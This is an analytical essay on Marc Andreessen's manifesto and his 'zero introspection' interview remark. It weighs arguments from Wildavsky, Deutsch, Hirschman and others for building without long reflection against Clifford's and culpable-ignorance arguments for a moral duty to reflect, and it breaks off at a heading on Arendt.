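# Whether Technology Leaders Should Reflect on Long-Term Consequences: Marc Andreessen's Case Against It and the Replies

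## What Andreessen wrote and said

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer turned investor and a prominent opponent of slowing technology down for fear of its effects. At the University of Illinois in 1993, he helped create Mosaic, one of the first web browsers. He then co-founded Netscape, which America Online bought for $4.2 billion. Since 2009 he and Ben Horowitz have run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, usually written a16z. It manages over $90 billion and has backed OpenAI, Airbnb, Coinbase and the weapons maker Anduril, according to the programme notes for the 20VC podcast interview *Marc Andreessen on The Future of Venture Capital* (2026). He has also sat for years on the board of Meta, the owner of Facebook, as Masnick and Bode of the blog Techdirt note.

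The present argument over whether technology leaders should reflect on long-term consequences stems from two of Andreessen's statements. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) listed "tech ethics", "risk management" and the Precautionary Principle among the names of a campaign against technology. In March 2026, he told a podcast host that he practises "zero" introspection. He did not spell out a doctrine of building without looking back or too far ahead in either place, and parts of both texts conflict with such a doctrine, though the two statements can suggest it when read together.

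Andreessen is a venture capitalist, and some of what he says about the past is advice to investors. A venture fund is a pool of money that commonly lasts about ten years. Pension funds, universities and wealthy families supply most of it. The managers buy shares in young private companies and hope to sell them later, when a bigger company buys the start-up or it lists on a stock exchange. They typically keep a yearly fee of around 2 percent of the pool and about a fifth of the profit. Most of the companies fail or return little more than the fund put in, so the fund's results depend on a few. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of twenty companies. Fifteen become worthless, four return what the fund put in, and one grows fiftyfold. The fund has turned $200 million into $540 million. If the managers had turned down the fiftyfold company and kept that $10 million in the bank, they would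 have ended with $50 million. Missing that one company would have cost the fund $490 million, far more than the $10 million it lost on each failure.

### The manifesto

Andreessen posted the manifesto on the website of his firm, a16z, on 16 October 2023. It runs to about 5,200 words under fifteen headings, and many of its paragraphs are single sentences that begin "We believe". Instead of notes, it has a list of "patron saints" to read, including Adam Smith, Ada Lovelace, three social-media accounts and the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti. Andreessen also reuses Marinetti's line about poetry as a violent assault on the unknown, replacing "poetry" with "technology". He denies that his philosophy is political or utopian. Meyer (2023) disagreed in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The firm still promotes the manifesto,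 and on 1 January 2026 it reissued a podcast episode about it, Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026).

Andreessen writes that economies can grow only through more people, more natural resources or better technology. He argues that developed countries are losing population and resources are limited, so technology is the only source of growth that never runs out. Since he believes "everything good is downstream of growth", he thinks holding back technology holds back everything else people value. He also believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology created. As examples, he says that farmers beat starvation with the Green Revolution, the higher-yielding crops of the mid-twentieth century, and that vaccines dealt with pandemics and the internet with isolation.

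Andreessen argues that markets reveal which technology is worth having. He calls the market economy a "discovery machine" and draws on Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist who argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among buyers and sellers and never reaches a central planner. When customers stop buying, the seller either learns and changes or goes out of business. In Andreessen's view, this process doesn't require anyone to be wise or even well-meaning. He also says inventors keep only a small share of the value of their inventions, so most of it goes to everyone else.

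The exchange he describes is between a willing buyer and a willing seller. If an exchange harms or benefits anyone else, economists call that effect an *externality*. For example, a factory's smoke may dirty a neighbour's washing, but customers who are happy with the factory's goods have no reason of their own to stop buying them. Much of the later dispute is about harms of this kind.

Andreessen argues that growth and markets together form the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Land. Prices fall, people have money left over, they want new things, and entrepreneurs invent and sell them. He uses *accelerationism* to mean driving this cycle through "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He wants to raise everyone to the energy use of the rich countries and then multiply the total by a thousand, and he thinks the world's population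 could easily pass 50 billion, with more people to come on other planets. He could not make these claims about the very long run if he thought it pointless to look decades ahead.

Andreessen then names his enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. He believes a sixty-year campaign has demoralised society under twelve phrases, including "existential risk", "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". His other enemies include stagnation, central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, and credentialed experts who never feel the consequences of their own advice. He writes that the Precautionary Principle would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire, and he wants it thrown out.

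That charge applies more to some versions of the principle than to others. The *Precautionary Principle* is a family of rules about what to do when a serious harm is possible but unproven. Take a new pesticide that may kill bees, where the studies conflict. Under a weak version, lack of proof is not a reason to do nothing, so the regulator may restrict the pesticide now, but it can also weigh the drawbacks of a restriction and decide against it. Under a strong version, the burden of proof is on the maker, and the regulator must keep the pesticide off the market until the maker shows that it is safe. Andreessen does not distinguish the two. His example of fire works against the strong version, since no early human could have shown that fire was safe. It is much less effective against the weak version, which would have allowed people to cook with fire while keeping it away from thatch.

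Other passages suggest that Andreessen does think about consequences. He sides with what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the Constrained Vision, which he takes to include "testing ideas empirically". He asks what world people are building for their children and grandchildren. He quotes the physicist David Deutsch on everyone's responsibility for what the future holds, and near the end he writes, "We owe the past, and the future", without saying exactly what is owed. His praise of testing is limited evidence of foresight. Testing an idea empirically means trying it and seeing what happens, and a company can do that for years without asking, before release, what might go wrong for people who never bought the product.

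Critics have also attributed words to Andreessen that he did not write. In *Marc Andreessen's Dangerously Unexamined Life*, an essay in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) writes that the manifesto accuses anyone who raises concerns about technology of having "blood on their hands". The phrase does not appear in the manifesto. Andreessen wrote that slowing artificial intelligence will cost lives, and that deaths which the missing AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". His wording is, if anything, harsher, but it condemns only slowing AI, and a person can raise concerns about AI without slowing its development.

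His most recent statement on the subject is milder. In *Let Chaos Reign, and Then Rein In Chaos*, Andreessen (2026) discusses how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, enter offices before anyone has decided what they may access. He welcomes the disorder as a sign that a technology matters, but accepts that someone has to rein it in "just the right amount". He is plainly not asking for a total absence of control, though the piece is a friendly notice of a company's product launch and too slight a basis for a theory of regulation.

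### The interview with David Senra

David Senra hosts Founders, a podcast about the lives of entrepreneurs, and says he has read around 410 biographies of them. In mid-March 2026 he released a long conversation with Andreessen, and a clip of about ninety seconds spread across social media. Senra remarked that Andreessen had no introspection. "Zero," Andreessen agreed. "As little as possible." When Senra asked why, Andreessen answered, "Move forward. Go," according to Versolexis' automatic transcript, *The World Is More Malleable Than You Think*. Andreessen added that people who dwell in the past get stuck there, and that he finds this a problem both at work and at home.

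He then gave a historical account in which Western civilisation first had to invent the individual, and individuals spent some centuries building companies and empires. In the 1910s and 1920s, he said, a "guilt-based whammy" arrived from Europe, a lot of it from Sigmund Freud's Vienna, and people were told to criticise themselves, feel guilty and look backwards. He said the great men of earlier times did none of this. Critics quickly disputed that claim, most often citing Socrates and Marcus Aurelius as counterexamples.

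Sources differ on the number of years in Andreessen's best-known sentence. Versolexis and a second automatic transcript, Sozai's *The World Is More Malleable Than You Think*, have him saying that "100 years ago" it would never have occurred to anybody to be introspective. Futrelle, Michaelson in *It Matters that Marc Andreessen is Sometimes Really Dumb*, and the British magazine UnHerd all quote him as saying 400 years. The larger number is probably correct, because Sozai's software mistranscribed another "400" a few seconds earlier, turning Senra's 400-odd biographies into "four, I think now 10". The difference matters little, because Andreessen added that great men had not done this "at any prior point".

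Some accounts also contain smaller errors. UnHerd reports that Andreessen blamed the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers of science, but in both transcripts he names only Freud, Freud's movement and Vienna. Versolexis attributes to Andreessen the remark that Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, did not wake up thinking about his "internal self", while *Against Introspection* (Leslie, 2026) attributes it to Senra.

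Andreessen qualified his view almost immediately. He told Senra that the best founders he had backed were generally low in introspection, but he tied this to neuroticism, the personality trait of being easily upset. He thinks many of the best founders have almost none of it, though some great ones have a lot. He considers calm nice to have but not necessary.

He also told a story about founders under pressure who take psychedelic drugs, become much more at peace, and quit to teach surfing in Indonesia. When he complained about this to the podcaster Andrew Huberman, Huberman asked how he knew they weren't happier. "Yeah, but their company is failing," Andreessen replied. He grants that such drugs may make him a better version of himself, but says he is not willing to find out. The story is about psychedelics rather than introspection itself, though he told it while answering Senra's question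 about introspective founders.

A little later Senra asked what gets him up in the morning. Andreessen joked that answering would take introspection, then more or less answered: the story he tells himself is that he competes with himself to become better informed and to "reach better conclusions". He must have examined his motives at least once to give that account, so "zero" is a boast or a provocation, and "as little as possible" is more accurate.

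Much of the dispute that followed was about what "introspection" means. *Introspection* ordinarily means examining one's own motives, feelings and past conduct. *Rumination* is repetitive, distressed dwelling on oneself or the past, and psychologists distinguish it from self-reflection driven by curiosity. Andreessen talks about guilt and getting stuck, which sounds like rumination, and Michaelson accuses him of confusing the two, as does a commentary in The American Bazaar. According to TBPN Digest's summary of a later interview, *David Senra on the Founders podcast, Marc Andreessen going viral* (2026), Senra uses "thinking" to mean solving problems and "introspection" to mean ruminating about the self. By those definitions, "zero introspection" is advice to solve problems without brooding, which hardly anyone would object to.

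Leslie thinks the critics also used the word too broadly. Benjamin Franklin is a poor counterexample because he worked methodically on his habits, which is not the same as exploring his inner life. That is fair, but the narrow reading justifies only part of what Andreessen said. Andreessen dismissed self-criticism and second-guessing in general, and a founder who checks whether last year's decision hurt anybody is doing both without brooding.

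### Three separate claims

Commentators tend to treat the interview and the manifesto as one argument. Futrelle, for example, moves straight from the podcast to a16z's military investments to the manifesto. This combines at least three claims, and a person can consistently accept any of them while rejecting the others.

Andreessen told Senra that looking inward or back makes people worse at building things. The manifesto offers little support for this claim about psychology and performance. In it, Andreessen rejects resentment and guilt, but he also wants technologists to be "deliberately and systematically transforming ourselves", which is hard to do without first examining oneself.

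Andreessen made his claim that investors should not let past failures guide them in a different conversation, with Harry Stebbings on 20VC, published on 30 March 2026. He calls the error the "scalded stove." An investor loses money on one kind of company and then avoids the whole category, even when the next great company appears in it. According to The a16z Show's summary in its rebroadcast, he reasons that passing on the next Google costs far more than making a bad investment. That is true for a venture fund if only the fund's own losses count, because a fund can lose no more than its stake in a company, while the harm the company does to outsiders has no such limit. Following his advice also takes some reflection, since an investor must notice that an old loss is influencing him before he can discount it.

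In the manifesto, Andreessen argues that society should not slow technology down out of concern for its long-term effects. This is a claim about policy and the sum of benefits and harms, not about anyone's inner life. In the interview, he comes closest to this argument when he dismisses the complaint that investors fund the wrong things. Nobody licensed us, he replies in the Versolexis transcript, and anybody is free to start a company. This is a defence of building without permission. He adds that the fate of the world over the next 1,500 years depends on the people who want to try, but he does not discuss there what harm their products might do.

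The claims need different kinds of evidence. Studies of self-reflection and performance are relevant to what Andreessen told Senra, and investors' returns are relevant to what he told Stebbings. The manifesto should be judged by how past technologies turned out and what was lost by holding some of them back. Treating the claims as one also obscures the difference between examining one's motives and considering a product's consequences. A chief executive who never thinks about her own motives may still pay for a ten-year safety study, while another who meditates every morning may sell a harmful product.

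Andreessen does not say in either the manifesto or the Senra interview that all deliberation is a waste. *Deliberation* means thinking through options and their likely effects before acting, which investors do for a living. He also thinks carefully about the past, spending several minutes of the interview on the writer James Burnham's theory of why professional managers replaced founders and on where he thinks it broke down. The disagreement is about *long-term reasoning*, a narrower kind of deliberation that considers effects years or decades away, including effects on people outside the transaction. Andreessen often reasons this way about good effects, but he resists letting fear of bad ones slow the work.

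The argument divides into three positions. The strongest version of Andreessen's is that builders should act without long reflection, because people learn more from trying things than from forecasting, and delay also harms people. Critics like Futrelle hold that reflection is a moral duty that grows with a person's power over others. The third position is that the amount of thought should depend on the decision, with quick action when a mistake would be easy to reverse and the most deliberation when nobody could undo it.

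## The case for acting without long reflection

No single writer sets out the whole case for building first and dealing with distant effects later. Andreessen gives parts of it, and some of the thinkers he recommends supply others. In its strongest form it runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has all the knowledge it would take to judge a new technology. Many separate people each have a little, and much of it does not exist until they have built and used the thing.
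2. So neither a builder nor a regulator can predict most of the long-term effects, good or bad.
3. People find the real dangers by trying things, making small mistakes and correcting them. They also grow richer and more knowledgeable this way, which helps them against dangers that nobody predicted.
4. Holding a technology back harms the people it would have helped, and their losses matter as much as any harm the technology does.
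5. People who study the difficulties beforehand give up projects they could have finished, because they do not foresee how inventive they will be.
6. Public alarm is a poor guide to danger, because every important technology has caused it and some of those who encourage it gain from restrictions.
7. Therefore builders should act without long reflection on distant effects and correct harms as they appear, and anyone who wants to stop them should have to show why.

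Andreessen argued for the fourth premise in an interview with James Pethokoukis, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. He borrowed a distinction between the seen and the unseen from Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist. People see an accident at a power station, but not the distant families who breathe wood smoke because nobody built a power station for them. Andreessen is right that a loss can be real without being visible, though we need evidence to know how many people delay has killed. A product's victims are also hard to see when its harm is slow or thinly spread. And anyone who counts the people a delayed technology would have saved is predicting its effects, which, according to the second premise, people can rarely do.

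### Scattered knowledge

Hayek was arguing against central economic planning, where his point is easiest to see. Suppose a frost ruins part of Brazil's coffee crop. A café owner in Leeds doesn't need to hear about it. Beans cost more, so he buys fewer or promotes his tea. Thousands of other buyers adjust too, each knowing things about his own customers that no ministry could collect. In the manifesto, Andreessen makes this a general rule that people with "local knowledge" should decide, because those at the centre know nothing.

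The rule works less well for externalities. A frost raises the price of coffee beans, but smoke from a roasting plant doesn't change the price of coffee. Hayek's argument therefore supports the manifesto's case against slowing technology only if makers learn of harms in some other way, such as through complaints, lawsuits or lost customers. It has no bearing on whether introspection makes a founder worse at his job. It also gives builders a reason to think ahead, because they have the local knowledge. An engineer who knows that a part cracks in cold weather can use that knowledge only if she considers what will happen in winter.

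### Trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky makes the fullest argument for finding dangers by experience. He contrasts anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, illustrates the difference with medicines. Keeping a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe is anticipation, while having an industry that can quickly develop drugs for a new disease is resilience.

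*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) traces Wildavsky's preference for resilience to three ideas. The first is that nobody can be sure what a new thing will do, or which imagined dangers will turn out to be real. The second is that the same thing can bring both safety and harm. A vaccine that protects a million children may make a few ill, and banning it to spare those few would leave the rest unprotected. Wildavsky therefore wants regulators to look for net benefit instead of the absence of harm. The third is that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks. A city's restaurants keep up with what people want to eat partly because individual restaurants go out of business all the time. Wildavsky found a parallel in the work of the ecologist C. S. Holling, who observed that populations in harsh, changeable climates absorbed extremes better than populations in mild ones.

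Wildavsky concludes that many people should make many small trials. Some will go wrong, but on a small scale, and everybody else will learn where the danger is. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a magazine review of the book, quotes his phrase for this, "interrogating the unknown". Forbidding any trial that might fail leaves old hazards in place, because nobody develops the safer replacement. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter he wrote days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) argued that early models are rarely reliable and that engineers build better ones by learning from their faults, so there can be no second generation if nobody is willing to build the first.

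He also thought that wealth protects people, whatever the danger turns out to be. In an entry on risk for the economics website Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky quote an estimate that a 15 percent rise in income makes a 45-year-old factory worker about as much safer as removing every hazard from his workplace would. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky compared two earthquakes of similar size, one that killed few people in Los Angeles in 1971 and one that killed thousands in Managua a year later. The example supports him less than it seems to, because California had been putting earthquake rules into its building laws since the 1930s, and such rules are a form of anticipation. Katzman (1988), in a friendly review of the book, accepted that richer societies are safer on average but doubted that additional wealth always adds safety, noting that people in Utah lived much longer than people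 in wealthier Nevada.

Wildavsky accepted anticipation under some conditions. The Econlib entry lists three things people must know for it to work: what the harm will be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Engineers know all three about steam boilers, so they can prevent explosions instead of learning from them. According to Short, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people could predict the danger well and knew what to do about it. If they had only one of these kinds of knowledge, he still leaned towards resilience.

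Elsewhere, Wildavsky's support for anticipation depended on the size of the danger. In the 1979 letter, he proposed guarding against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils and dealing with the rest as they came. He conceded that relying on resilience alone would overload people's capacity to respond. He also said he would want to limit nuclear power if it seemed likely to dominate the energy industry, because a country with several sources of energy can cope when one fails. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that in a world so precarious that the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

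These tests can conflict. If a technology might cause a disaster that nobody understands, the lack of understanding favours resilience, but the disaster's possible size favours prevention. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, compared resilience with risk analysis for such threats and found them about equally suitable.

Short also disputed Wildavsky's argument that new things must bring more safety than danger, since society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving. Short replied that many of those hazards had existed before scientists discovered them through better monitoring, which governments had done much to make possible. He also thought Wildavsky paid too little attention to fairness, because the people hurt by an experiment often did not choose to run it.

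Wildavsky's reasoning supports the manifesto's claim about policy if trials are small, failures show up quickly, and one failure does not set off others. It also lends some support to what Andreessen told Stebbings about investors, since one failed company is only one trial of an idea. But it counts against telling founders not to look back, because people learn from errors by examining them and will probably repeat those they never examine.

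### Knowledge as protection

Wildavsky valued knowledge as one resource among several, but the physicist David Deutsch bases his whole argument on it. In *The Principle of Optimism*, a passage from his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch writes that "all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge". He means that when people try to improve something and fail, it is always because they did not know enough in time. He is not predicting that things will turn out well. He told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that only the laws of physics put an absolute limit on what people can find out.

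Deutsch thinks slowing the growth of knowledge is dangerous because people need the knowledge to solve a problem in time. New problems, such as a virus, an asteroid or a failed harvest, will arrive whatever people do. Nobody can make specific plans for a problem nobody has imagined, so the best preparation is general knowledge and the wealth to use it. A society that learns more slowly stays defenceless for longer. Deutsch adds that many past civilisations collapsed because they lacked knowledge they could have had, and that more caution about innovation would have saved few of them, if any.

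Deutsch then argues that the Precautionary Principle contradicts itself. Conjectures and Refutations' *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019) quotes his distinction between blind optimism, which is acting as if one knows the bad outcomes won't happen, and blind pessimism, his name for the Precautionary Principle. He takes the principle to mean avoiding everything not known to be safe. But nobody knows that carrying on with only today's knowledge is safe, so anyone who applied the rule consistently would have to avoid that too. Like Andreessen's example of fire, this argument works against the strong version of the principle but not the weak one.

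In *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015), Deutsch and the astronomer Martin Rees debated how far such optimism can go. Rees was hopeful about technology but pessimistic about politics, and warned of catastrophic risks. Deutsch also takes these risks seriously. He told Horgan that his greatest worry is that people with evil ideologies hold weapons of mass destruction and nobody has a plan for defending everyone else. So his argument works only if people learn how to protect themselves before somebody uses new knowledge to do irreparable damage.

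Deutsch's principle supports the manifesto's opposition to restrictions on research better than its opposition to safety studies that delay a product. A company that spends a year finding out how its product affects people's sleep adds to human knowledge, while a rival that launches at once and keeps its complaint figures secret mostly adds to its sales. The principle also gives no support to "zero" introspection. If failures come from not knowing enough, a founder whose last company failed has good reason to ask what he did not know.

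### Useful ignorance

The economist Albert Hirschman came closest to saying that people do better by not thinking too far ahead. *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) begins with the Karnaphuli paper mill, which opened in 1953 in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The mill got about 85 percent of its raw material from one variety of bamboo. In its seventh year, the mill was in serious trouble because the bamboo had flowered, as it does once in 50 to 70 years, and then died. The dead stems fell apart as they floated down the river, and the new shoots needed years to grow.

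The managers temporarily imported pulp, at some expense. Then they arranged to collect bamboo from villages across the country, cut other kinds of timber, and began research into faster-growing plants, with a trial plantation of six square miles. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than its planners had intended. He also thought that planners who foresaw all such troubles would probably never start.

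Hirschman argued that creativity always takes people by surprise, so they cannot count on it when they plan. They therefore underestimate their ability to solve problems, and will attempt a hard task only if they underestimate its difficulty by about as much. Suppose a mill will earn 100 and cost 70 to run. A problem will add 50 to the cost if the managers use familiar methods, but they will think of a solution that reduces this to 20. A planner who foresees the problem but not the solution expects to lose 20 and doesn't build. A planner who foresees neither expects to gain 30, builds, and ends up gaining 10. Hirschman called whatever conceals the difficulty the "Hiding Hand", after Adam Smith's invisible hand. The danger is that nobody finds the solution, in which case the second planner loses 20.

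Hirschman also thought that trouble must not appear too early, because people work hardest to rescue a project when they have already put a lot of money and pride into it. A British scheme to grow groundnuts in East Africa ran into difficulties within a few years, and its managers gave up. The Owen Falls power station in Uganda had similar financial troubles, but its managers built transmission lines and found new customers in Kenya and in smaller Ugandan towns. Hirschman added that the station's survival did not prove it had been a good investment.

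This is the only argument that gives much support to what Andreessen told Senra, since it suggests that too much thinking can stop able people from building. It also fits his advice to Stebbings, because an investor who has lost money on one kind of company knows its difficulties well but cannot know what the next founder will invent to overcome them. The argument works only if people underrate themselves and usually find solutions. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, has challenged Hirschman's evidence on the second point, and Room (2018) has replied to him in *The Hiding Hand*.

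The first condition fits Silicon Valley poorly. Hirschman thought the Hiding Hand was most useful to cautious people with little experience of solving problems, and less necessary in rich countries. Andreessen looks for founders who are unusually hard to frighten, and they probably need less encouragement than almost anyone to ignore difficulties. Hirschman called such ignorance a "crutch", warned of "grave dangers" in relying on it, and hoped planners would soon learn to do without it. He also disagreed with the French theorist Georges Sorel, who did not want anyone to compare a movement's promises with its achievements. The troubles in Hirschman's examples fell mainly on the projects themselves, and he did not argue that a mill's owners should avoid finding out what it discharges into the river.

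### Permission and proof

If nobody can settle a technology's effects beforehand, it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. Virginia Postrel, whom Andreessen lists among his patron saints, divides people in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998) by their attitude to an open-ended future. The people she calls dynamists accept that nobody knows where trial and error will lead, and want a few general rules within which people may experiment. Their opponents want either to bring back the past or to have experts direct the future. Postrel sets no formal standard of proof, but in her view innovators do not have to justify an experiment to the authorities before trying it, and critics can respond by arguing, competing or refusing to buy.

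In the mid-2000s, the philosopher Max More proposed a more explicit rule, the proactionary principle. It places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology and requires them to count what people would lose. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who credits Wildavsky with inspiring him, reached a similar position in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He wants the law to allow experiments by default unless an opponent can make a strong case that they will cause serious harm, but he accepts some precaution where the threatened harm is immediate, catastrophic and irreversible.

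The choice of rule can decide the dispute over the pesticide that may kill bees. Under a strong precautionary rule, the maker loses because the studies conflict and it cannot prove the pesticide safe. Under More's or Thierer's rule, the beekeepers are likely to lose on the same studies because they cannot prove it harmful. However, the maker usually has more of the evidence, including test results that the beekeepers have never seen. Putting the burden of proof on critics is reasonable only if they can get the evidence and if stopping the product at that point would still do some good.

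Opponents of the Precautionary Principle often criticize a strong version of it while quoting a weak one. In the Econlib entry, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky complain that the principle excuses regulators from asking whether a rule does more good than harm. As an example, they quote a 2003 San Francisco ordinance that bars the city from treating a lack of full scientific certainty as sufficient reason to postpone protective measures. The quoted passage does not stop the city from counting the costs of those measures or deciding that they are too high.

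Postrel, More and Thierer support the manifesto's claim about policy and Andreessen's remark to Senra that nobody licensed him to invest. They address what the law should allow, which is separate from what a careful builder should think about. For example, American newspapers need no licence to print a story, but good editors still check the facts. More also wants people to assess risks and benefits openly and scientifically, which takes a fair amount of deliberation.

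### Moral panics

In June 2023, four months before the manifesto, Andreessen (2023) argued against the fear of artificial intelligence in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, by which he means a fear that spreads until many people believe the technology will destroy the world or society. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes him as saying that a panic takes "what may be a legitimate concern" and inflates it into hysteria. Andreessen grants that many technologies, often ones that also did enormous good, have had bad results, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about.

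Andreessen then asks who would benefit from restricting AI, using a comparison to Prohibition that the economist Bruce Yandle made famous. Baptists wanted a ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers welcomed it because they profited from illegal sales. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Andreessen sees both groups in the AI debate. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are mainly the heads of established AI companies, who would profit from rules that new competitors could not afford to follow.

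People who warn about a technology can stand to gain from rules on it, which is a good reason to check whom a proposed rule protects. But their warnings may still be true. Andreessen also has a financial interest, because his firm invests in AI companies that could lose money under strict rules. His list of panics is selective, since it includes technologies that most people are glad to have and leaves out asbestos. It also includes cars, which kill more than a million people a year in crashes, so people who worried about them had a point.

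The argument is more convincing as a warning about evidence. If people panic about every new technology, harmless or not, their panic is almost no evidence of whether the latest one is dangerous. This supports the manifesto's case against rules made in a fright, but it is no reason to think a technology is safe, so somebody still has to examine each fear. Wladawsky-Berger examines the fear about jobs. He allows that worries about AI's long-term effect on work may be unlike any others, then compares the changes AI might bring with the movement of workers out of farming in the early twentieth century and out of manufacturing in recent decades. A company that sells AI could examine fears about its own product in the same way, and would usually have better data.

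## The case that reflection is a moral duty

A company may be better placed than anyone to examine the fears about its product, and several philosophers have argued, for different reasons, that it would be wrong not to. After the Senra interview, *Zero Introspection* (2026), an essay from the American ethics institute Carnegie Council, accused Andreessen of calling ethical reflection useless. It added that free markets and human rights, which helped make him rich, came out of a long tradition of such reflection. But Andreessen was talking about introspection, and people can think hard about right and wrong without much of it. An argument for a duty to reflect therefore has to explain what kind of reflection people owe, and to whom.

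### Clifford's shipowner

In *The Ethics of Belief*, the English mathematician William Clifford (1877) imagined a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. She is old, was not very well built, and has often needed repairs. The owner has doubts about her, but an overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that she has come home safely from every voyage, trusts in Providence, and stops suspecting the builders of dishonesty, until he sincerely believes she is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

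Clifford holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths. The owner's sincerity is no defence, because the evidence in front of him gave him "no right to believe" that the ship was sound. Clifford says the owner would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, though "not found out", because later events cannot change whether an action was right or wrong. The owner did wrong before the ship sailed, when he suppressed a doubt that he could have investigated.

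A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anybody has behaved as badly as one who kills a child, even though only the second has a death to answer for. Many people would resist Clifford's view because they blame the second driver more, but his argument depends only on the two having behaved equally badly. It applies to products as well as ships, so a launch that hurts nobody does not prove that the company took enough care.

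The owner was unhappy and dwelling on his doubts, and he got over them, as he might well have been advised to do. His mistake was to do it by persuading himself instead of having the ship inspected. So Clifford mainly asks for inquiry, which needs only a little introspection. He approves of an owner who says he is certain of his ship but will have her examined anyway. But he warns that a man who already believes something, or wants to, cannot investigate it as fairly as a man in real doubt. The owner therefore has to notice that he wants the ship to be sound, or leave the inspection to someone with no stake in the result.

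Clifford concluded that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". The American philosopher William James objected in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that people who wait for proof risk missing truths, and that some things come true only because somebody believed in them first. A founder who is sure her company will survive may work harder and hire better people, and so make it survive. James thought it was healthier to worry less about error than Clifford did.

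James's point holds for facts that depend on the believer's own efforts, as a company's survival partly does. It doesn't hold for whether a hull leaks. Clifford wrote that a man who says he is too busy to study a question "should have no time to believe." But he allowed people to act on probabilities before they have enough evidence to believe, because acting is often how they get the evidence. Under his rule, a company could run the small trials that Wildavsky recommended, but could not assure customers that it already knew the product was safe.

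### Culpable ignorance

The shipowner suppressed his doubts, but other people do harm without suspecting that they might, and ignorance is usually an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a gym wall, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John is not to blame if nobody could have expected him to know what the button did. But if he works at the gym and never bothered to read the warning sign above the button, his ignorance is his own fault, which philosophers call *culpable ignorance*.

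In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith asked whether such a person is to blame for the harm as well as for the earlier failure that left him ignorant, which she called a "benighting act". In her terms, conservatives say that culpable ignorance does not excuse the harm, moderates say that it partly does, and liberals say that it fully does, though the person is still to blame for the benighting act.

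Suppose two companies skip the same safety test to save a month. One company's product turns out to be harmless, while the other's injures a hundred people. Both companies knew the same things and made the same choice, so the outcomes differ only by luck. Smith concluded that Conservatives and Moderates can blame the second company more only if they accept that luck affects how much blame people deserve. She now thinks that even this does not fully support them, and that they have no good argument. On the Liberal view, the companies are to blame for skipping the test but not for the injuries. A Liberal would therefore agree with Clifford that the shipowner is equally guilty whether or not the ship sinks, but would deny that he is guilty of the deaths.

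Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and other philosophers excuse even more people. Their argument has four steps:

1. A person who does harm in ignorance is to blame for it only if he is to blame for being ignorant.
2. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, so he is to blame for his ignorance only if he is to blame for something he did earlier that caused it, such as ignoring a sign.
3. He is to blame for that earlier act only if he knew at the time that it was wrong and what it might lead to.
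4. If he did not know, he was ignorant then too, and the same questions apply to that earlier ignorance.

Blame must therefore trace back to a moment when somebody knowingly did wrong, and such moments may be rare. A founder who skipped a safety test because every other company in the industry did may never have knowingly done wrong.

Critics mostly attack the third step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this step seems to let people escape blame by never thinking about whether their actions are right, which is hard to accept. Some critics reply that people can be blamed for what they know, even when they aren't thinking about it. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and feeds him the wrong food seems to be at fault. Philosophers also disagree about how precisely a person must foresee the harm. Some say he must have expected that particular kind of injury, while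 others say it is enough that he expected somebody to get hurt. The second standard would cover a company that knew its product would harm some users but didn't know how.

Even the four-step argument does not excuse a chief executive who suspects that a product is harmful and tells her staff not to study it, if she knows that doing so is wrong. It more readily excuses someone who has never wondered whether the product is harmful. Whether it excuses a leader who practises "zero" introspection depends on why he adopted the habit. Andreessen's stated reason was that people who dwell on the past get stuck, which is different from planning to stay ignorant.

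### Arendt on thoughtlessness

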